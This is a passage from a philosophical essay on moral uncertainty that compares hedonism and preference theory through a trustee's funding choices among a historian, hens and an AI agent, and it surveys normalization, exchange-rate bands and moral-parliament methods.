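Another reply is that the arrival of AI agents does not change the rate. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors take the weights from a fundamental prior, which no evidence can change. If the prior is the same for everyone, a trustee in 1900 should have used the same rate as a trustee today.

That is correct, but it doesn't justify calibrating on humans alone. The fundamental prior already gives some weight to decisions about AI agents, so the rate based on it was never based only on humans. A trustee who used only human options would have been wrong even in 1900.

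The current trustee would also have to find out what the prior is. Suppose it contains only decisions about the agent and decisions like the choice among plans A to D, and that she averages the variances within decisions. The next table gives her rate for different weights on decisions about the agent.

| Weight on decisions about the agent | r | Score of plan A | Score of the agent's success |
|---|---|---|---|
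| 0.1% | 1.98 | 7.98 | 19.8 |
| 1% | 1.82 | 7.82 | 18.2 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 7.11 | 11.1 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 6.44 | 4.4 |

The human-only rate is a good approximation if the weight is 1% or less. The choice between the painkillers and the electricity changes when the weight reaches about 29%.

Observing how common AI agents are would not help her find the right weight, because the prior comes before any observation. If the prior is only a psychological fact about her, she has to work out what she would have expected before she knew anything, including what a computer is. If rationality determines the prior, she needs an argument for one set of weights.

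Such a prior also has to include decisions about beings she now has evidence against. Before she had any evidence, she could hardly have ruled out angels with strong wishes and no sensations. The decision about the historian's painkillers would therefore depend partly on how likely she would then have thought she was to face decisions about angels.

Large numbers of agents cause a further difficulty. If all the agents in a decision share a goal, the variance of P grows with the square of their number. If the prior probability of facing at least N such agents fell only in proportion to 1/N², the average variance of P would be infinite. The rate would then be zero if the agents certainly felt nothing. But nobody could be certain of that before considering any evidence. If the prior includes the possibility that they have feelings, the variance of H can also be infinite, and the ratio is then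 undefined.

Boards face an extra problem because their members may have different priors. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors say that using variance to compare different people's preferences requires one set of credences for everyone, and they point out that combining people's preferences requires this anyway. That is a fair defence of their method, but a board of five trustees would still have to agree on a common prior before any of them could calculate the rate.

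A fixed rate is possible, but the trustee has no way of finding out what it is. She would find it easier to take the weights from her current credences, since she can estimate how often the fund will face decisions about AI agents over the next few years. She would then have to keep revising the rate as AI agents became more common.

### What the trustee wants the rate to do

Whether the human rate survives depends on which of the three purposes of normalization the trustee has in mind.

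If she wants to know how hedonism and preference theory really compare, she can keep a rate calibrated on humans after adding animals and AI agents, provided that she based it on judgments about lives in which both goods matter and not on the spread of her options. She also has to check that her reasons for counting the new beings haven't changed her view of human pleasure or human preferences. At the pluralist theory's rate of 1.5, the agent's success scores 15 and plan A scores 7.5. Preference theory then has the larger spread over her six options, but this gives her no reason to change the rate, because she believes that more is at stake on preference theory.

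Calibrating on humans alone fails if she wants to stop theories with enormous stakes from dominating her decisions. It places no limit on the influence of preference theory as the number of agents grows, and 100 agents were already enough for that theory to outweigh a credence of over 99% in hedonism. To limit that influence, she has to calibrate on the options that produce it too, even though this means representing the agents' stakes as smaller than she believes they are.

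Third, she may want a workable scale for two theories that can't really be compared. The human rate then works well enough as long as her decisions affect only humans, or at least never force her to choose between helping humans and helping AI agents. Once she has to make that choice, the rate gives preference theory more influence than her credence in it supports. She can't defend this by saying that the stakes are higher under preference theory, because on this view there is no fact about whether they are.

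She could still keep the rate at 2 for consistency. A constant rate stops her from committing herself to a plan that is worse on both theories, as she would with a varying rate in Gustafsson's example of the risky and safe treatments. But a constant rate of 0.60 would do this just as well, so consistency gives her no reason to prefer the rate calibrated on humans.

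## Separate rates for each kind of being, and other alternatives

So far the trustee has looked for one rate to use for every being. She could instead keep a separate rate for each kind, calculated only from the options for that kind. Then adding hens or AI agents to the fund's work could not change how she weighs the historian's pain against her book.

### A rate for each kind

To normalize within kinds, the trustee divides each kind's H and P values by their standard deviations over that kind's options, then adds up the results.

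| Kind | Score of one hedonic unit | Score of one preference unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1/4.47 = 0.22 | 1/2.24 = 0.45 | 2 |
| Animal | 1/20 = 0.05 | 1/1 = 1 | 20 |
| AI | undefined | 1/10 = 0.1 | undefined |

The formula s(H)/s(P) gives zero for the AI agent, which is unusable as a rate because normalizing the agent's hedonic values would mean dividing by zero. If the trustee leaves hedonism out for this kind of being, as *Intertheoretic utility comparison* does with any theory that is constant across all of an agent's policies, the agent's success scores 1 and plan A scores 1.79. She should then buy the painkillers rather than the electricity.

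Now suppose she comes to think there is a one in a million chance that the agent would enjoy finishing. Its expected hedonic values are then 0.00001 and −0.00001, and dividing by their standard deviation turns them into 1 and −1. The agent's success then scores 2, so she should buy the electricity. Such a small chance would barely change a pooled rate.

Each rate still depends on the options within its kind. Adding the patient with cluster headaches would raise the human rate from 2 to 5.2, as before. The trustee must also decide what counts as a kind. If she groups the hens with the chimpanzee from the earlier example, whose options are worth 30 and −30 on both theories, the animal rate falls from 20 to 1.2.

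### Overruling both theories

A worse problem arises when an option affects more than one kind of being. Suppose the lighter dose in plan B is cheaper, and the money saved would pay for a treatment that eases the hens' pain but keeps them confined, which they dislike. The table compares plan B plus this treatment with plan A alone.

| Who is affected | Change in H | Change in P | Change in normalized score |
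|---|---|---|---|
| Historian | −4 | +2 | −0.89 + 0.89 = 0 |
| Hens | +6 | −1 | +0.30 − 1 = −0.70 |
| Total | +2 | +1 | −0.70 |

The package is better by 2 on hedonism and by 1 on preference theory. With any single positive rate r, its total is therefore higher by 2 + r. But normalizing separately within each kind of being makes its total 0.70 lower, so the trustee would have to reject a package that is better whichever theory is true.

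Adjusting the separate rates can't fix this. A change that takes one hedonic unit from the hens and gives it to the historian is neutral on both theories, but it raises the normalized score by 0.17. The score would still rise if the change also made things very slightly worse on both theories. To rule out all such cases, a hedonic unit must count the same for every kind of being, and so must a preference unit. The rate is then the same for every kind too.

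Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, prove a related result about credences that differ from one action to another. They have in mind a robot that gives utilitarianism less weight when it assesses an action whose consequences it can't predict well. The weak Pareto principle requires that if every theory ranks one action above another, the combined ranking does so too. According to their theorem, a method of combining theories and a rule for adjusting credences together violate this principle if they meet two conditions:

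- Whenever some theory gives action *a* a higher value than some theory, possibly a different one, gives action *b*, there are credences for each action that put *a* ahead of *b*.
- Some context would turn the robot's initial credences into any chosen set of credences for each action.

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness meets the first condition. Szabo and Modgil consider two rules for adjusting credences, one that multiplies the contextual factors together and one that takes the smallest factor. Both rules meet the second condition. The theorem shows that violations can occur with these rules, but not that they occur whenever credences vary.

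In their example, a firefighting robot can go left to save a store of scarce insulin or right to save an unconscious patient. One version of utilitarianism values going left at 1 and going right at 0, and another values them at 4 and 3. Because its computing power is limited, the robot uses credences of 0.6 and 0.4 in the two theories when it evaluates going left, but 0.13 and 0.87 when it evaluates going right. Going left scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 and going right scores 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61, so the robot goes right although both theories rank left higher.

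The theorem takes the theories' values as already comparable and isn't about welfare or exchange rates. It is relevant to the trustee because a rate affects her ranking in the same way as a credence. With r held at 1, the historian's rate of 2 is equivalent to a credence of ⅓ in hedonism, and the hens' rate of 20 to a credence of 1/21. The trustee's weights vary between kinds of being rather than between actions, as Szabo and Modgil's do, but this makes no difference when each option affects only one kind. A plan worth 1 to the historian on both theories would score 0.67, and a plan worth 0.9 to the hens on both would score 0.95.

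Szabo and Modgil see the violation as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within separate groups reverses when the groups are combined. They don't regard it as a defect. Their example is admissions at Berkeley, where women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six largest departments but a lower rate overall, largely because more of them applied to departments that were hard to get into. The comparison explains how the reversal happens but doesn't justify acting on it. Both sets of admission figures were correct, but the robot has to choose one room, and every theory it takes seriously favours the room it rejects. If its predictions are unreliable, it would do better to correct them.

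The trustee has even less justification than the robot. The rate of 20 is high only because her options make little difference to what the hens want, not because preference theory is especially accurate about hens. If she thought that only pleasure mattered for hens and only preferences mattered for people, she would have a third theory of welfare, with its own values for every option, and could give it some credence.

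### The best lives of a mouse and a human

The objection from unanimity assumes that each theory can add the historian's welfare to the hens'. Someone who doubts this could rescale each individual's welfare before adding, using the zero-one rule that economists proposed for people. On each theory, a being's worst possible life counts as 0 and its best as 1. The best and worst lives of a mouse are then as far apart as those of a human.

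Suppose, for simplicity, that the flock is a single hen and that the trustee's best and worst options are also the best and worst possible lives. The historian's values span 12 on hedonism and 6 on preference theory, and the hen's span 40 and 2. The package of plan B and the hen's treatment is then worth −4/12 + 6/40 = −0.18 on hedonism and 2/6 − 1/2 = −0.17 on preference theory. Both values are now negative, so rejecting the package no longer contradicts either theory. But the rule gets this result by replacing the theories' original totals, on which the hen gained more pleasure than the historian lost.

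Whether the rule is right depends on whether species differ in their capacity for welfare. Višak (2022) contrasts two views in *Capacity for Welfare across Species*. The philosopher Shelly Kagan defends the difference view, on which beings with greater cognitive or emotional capacities can have much more welfare. Kagan infers that death harms a person more than a mouse, because the person has far more to lose. He quotes R. G. Frey's claim that even the fullest mouse life does not approach a full human one. Višak defends the equality view, on which all beings that have welfare have the same capacity for it, so a barely happy human is probably worse off than the happiest pig.

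Višak finds something like the equality view in the work of animal welfare scientists. Mark Bracke, for example, scored farming systems from 1 to 4 on how well they met animals' needs. Dairy cows at pasture averaged 3.19 and hens in battery cages 2.16, and he concluded that the cows were better off. That conclusion follows only if a fully satisfied hen has as much welfare as a fully satisfied cow. Otherwise, the scores measure only how close each animal comes to the best life for its own kind.

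Kagan considers the objection that humans are prejudiced in favour of their own lives, and that a dog or a squirrel might rank its own kind first. He replies that an animal able to make such comparisons would count as a person in his sense. This reply doesn't show that the abilities people have and mice lack add to welfare, which Višak doubts. If Višak is right, the zero-one rule compares species correctly, but because of facts about welfare, not because equal ranges are fair. If the difference view is right, the rule can be badly wrong. Compared with Rethink Priorities' median estimates of welfare ranges, equal ranges would triple the weight of a chicken and multiply that of a shrimp by about 32.

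The rule is hardest to accept when applied to AI agents. Under preference theory, a program whose only preference was to win one game of chess would have as much at stake in that game as a person has in the difference between the best and worst possible lives. If the program might also have faint feelings, the range of those feelings would count as a full hedonic range.

The rule uses possible lives, so the trustee's list of options doesn't affect it, but she still has to decide which lives are possible. A drug that made people far happier than anyone has ever been would widen the human hedonic range and so reduce the weight of every ordinary human pleasure. She also has to ignore any difference in capacity between species, and she stipulates that the two theories' full ranges are equal.

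### The value of a dollar

A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggests setting the rate so that one dollar has the same value on every theory. This would stop remote possibilities, such as catastrophes that nobody would choose, from determining the rate.

Suppose each of the trustee's good options costs $1,000. If she can help only the historian, $1,000 buys at most 6 hedonic units, through plan A, or 3 preference units, through plan B, so r = 6/3 = 2. If she can also pay for the agent's electricity, $1,000 buys up to 10 preference units and r falls to 0.6. If she can treat the hens instead, r = 20/3 = 6.7, and with both options available, r is 2 again. Range normalization gave the same rates because, in this example, each theory's worst option is as bad as its best is good. Adding a worse plan D would not change a rate based on dollars, but that rate still changes when helping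 animals or AI agents becomes a better use of money.

Three objections came up in the discussion of the proposal. One is that a theory on which money does little good would get enormous weight. If $1,000 bought only 0.006 hedonic units, r would be 0.002, and one hedonic unit would count as much as 500 preference units. The commenter suggested using a small share of everything the agent owns instead of dollars alone, and thought the danger was limited because such a theory would rarely recommend spending money. It could still dominate choices that cost nothing.

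Another objection is that the value of one more dollar reflects only small changes from the current situation. Two theories that agree closely about most outcomes can differ greatly about how much good the next dollar does, and so get very different weights. The commenter replied that most decisions concern small changes. That seems fair for a household budget, but less so for deciding whether to run ten thousand agents.

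The commenter who made the proposal also raised the most serious objection to it. When the trustee spends less on what one theory values, the next dollar spent on it usually does more good. Equalizing the value of a dollar then lowers that theory's weight, so she spends even less on it, and its share may fall to zero.

Suppose the value on each theory grows with the logarithm of the money spent on it, and the trustee spends half her budget on each. If her credence in hedonism is 0.4, hedonism's share falls to 40% when she first revises the budget, then to 31% and 23% as she recalculates the rate, and below 2% after ten revisions. With equal credences the shares don't change, but this is no better, because the method would justify giving hedonism 90% just as well as 50%. A split is best when the last dollar does equal good on both sides, and the method sets the rate so that this is true of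 the current split, whatever it is.

The commenter concluded that the method might work for learning a person's values but not for moral uncertainty. The trustee could calculate the rate once and keep it, but the rate would depend on whatever she was spending at the time.

### A band of rates

If no method gives a convincing rate, the trustee could use a band of rates and act only when the same option wins throughout the band. Checking the two ends of the band is enough. One option's lead over another is the difference in H plus r times the difference in P, which changes linearly with r, so an option that leads at both ends also leads everywhere in between.

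The next table uses two bands. The first, from 0.6 to 6.7, contains the rates she got by adding the agent, the hens or both to the historian's plans. The second, from 1 to 4, is the rough human rate considered earlier.

| Choice | Tie at r = | Rates from 0.6 to 6.7 | Rates from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A or plan B | 2 | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| The agent's success or plan A | 0.67 | Unsettled | The agent |
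| The agent's success or plan B | 0.29 | The agent | The agent |
| Curing the hens or the agent's success | 2.2 | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Curing the hens or plan B | 9 | The hens | The hens |

Even with the wide band, two of the five choices have the same winner at every rate in the band. An option that is better on both theories wins at every positive rate, so using a band never means choosing an option that both theories rank lower.

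If the band's limits come from normalization, they depend on the options counted. With 10,000 agents that shared a goal, the lower limit would fall almost to zero, and the choice between an agent's success and plan B would become unsettled too. Limits based on judgments about value avoid this problem. Lohmar (2025, *Journal of Practical Ethics*) assumes that welfare ranges are at least imprecisely comparable, so that one can be at least N times as large as another even if no exact ratio is correct. Exchange rates could likewise have a lower limit and no upper one.

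A band of rates often leaves her without an answer, especially when the theories conflict, which is when she most needs one. If she allowed every positive rate, she could rank one option above another only if neither theory ranked it lower. She also needs a rule for choices that the band leaves unsettled. If the rule lets her pick either option, she could exchange plan A for plan B, and then B for the slightly worse version of A from the earlier example, which is worth 5 and 0.5. Rates from 1 to 4 leave both exchanges unsettled, yet she ends up with a plan that is worse on both theories. She can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse on both theories than one she has already given up, but then her decision depends on her past choices as well as her current options.

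### Methods that need no rate

Some rules for moral uncertainty drop expected choiceworthiness but still need a rate. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) propose ranking options by a median, or by a mean that leaves out extreme values, so that an improbable theory with huge stakes can't dominate. They assume that all the theories already share a scale. With only two theories, the credence-weighted median is the value on the likelier one, so the trustee would follow her favourite theory.

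Following the favourite theory needs no rate. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) compares this rule with two others using the case of Kira, who is choosing her dinner. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that vertebrates' welfare matters too, 10% that all animals' welfare matters, and 20% that eating pork is always wrong.

| Dish | Permissible if | Total credence |
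|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Only humans matter | 40% |
| Linguine with clams | Vertebrates matter, or pork is forbidden | 50% |
| Lentil curry | All animals matter, or pork is forbidden | 30% |

She would order the pork pie if she followed her favourite theory, and the clams if she chose the option most likely to be permissible. The curry is the only dish that isn't strongly objectionable under any of the four views, but neither rule selects it, because neither accounts for how much is at stake.

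Among the methods considered here, following the favourite theory depends least on the option set. Adding hens or AI agents can't change which theory the trustee finds most likely, or how that theory ranks the historian's plans. But the rule ignores stakes, is open to Gustafsson's objection about choices made in sequence, and depends on how she divides up theories. Suppose her credence is 45% in hedonism and 55% in preference theory, with the 55% split evenly between a version that counts preferences about events after death and one that doesn't. Hedonism is then her favourite theory, so under this rule she should choose plan A, although she is 55% confident that B is better. Choosing the option most likely to be permissible solves this problem, but can lead to cyclic choices when there are three theories.

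Newberry and Ord recommend a moral parliament, an idea that Nick Bostrom suggested. The agent imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes actually wins. This gives even a large majority a reason to compromise.

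If the trustee has equal credence in the two theories, the delegates expect that failing to agree will lead to an even lottery between A and B, worth 4 on hedonism and 2 on preference theory. Suppose someone proposes a plan worth 5 and 2.5. Both groups do better by voting for it, and nobody has to compare a hedonic unit with a preference unit. Newberry and Ord also see an advantage in a parliament being able to choose compromises that maximizing expected choiceworthiness would reject at every rate. A plan worth 3.9 and 1.9 is one example, but both groups would prefer the lottery, so it is unclear why choosing that plan would be an advantage.

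Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, turns the parliament into a formula. Each theory distributes the same number of votes among the available options in proportion to their values, which may not be negative. If the trustee sets the worst of her four plans to zero on each theory, the H values add up to 24 and the P values to 12, so r = 2. If she instead sets the worst plan to 4 on hedonism, the H values add up to 40 and r is 3.3. The rate therefore again depends on the options, and also on an arbitrary choice of zero.

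Bargaining doesn't remove the dependence on options either. Newberry and Ord allow delegates to trade votes between decisions. Suppose the parliament decides on the historian's care and, separately, on whether the agent finishes its catalogue. The hedonist delegates don't care about the agent, so if they vote at random on it, the agent has a 75% chance of finishing. They could offer to vote for its success if the other delegates accept plan A. This raises the expected total from 2 + 5 = 7 to 1 + 10 = 11 for preference theory and from 4 to 6 for hedonism, so both sides should accept. The historian then gets the stronger painkillers because the fund also supports an AI agent. Adding the agent to the pool had the same effect on her care when the trustee used variance. A rule against trading votes on matters to which a theory is indifferent would block this deal, but it wouldn't block a similar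 deal over an agent with very faint feelings.

Newberry and Ord acknowledge a dilemma about how many decisions a parliament should consider together. If it takes them one at a time, its choices can be cyclic, and it can settle on a series of decisions that every theory ranks below another series. If it takes all the decisions of a lifetime together, these problems disappear, but nobody could work out what it would decide. They recommend using common sense about when to convene it. The trustee must therefore judge whether decisions about AI agents belong in the same session as decisions about the historian, and in this example that judgment determines which painkillers the historian gets.
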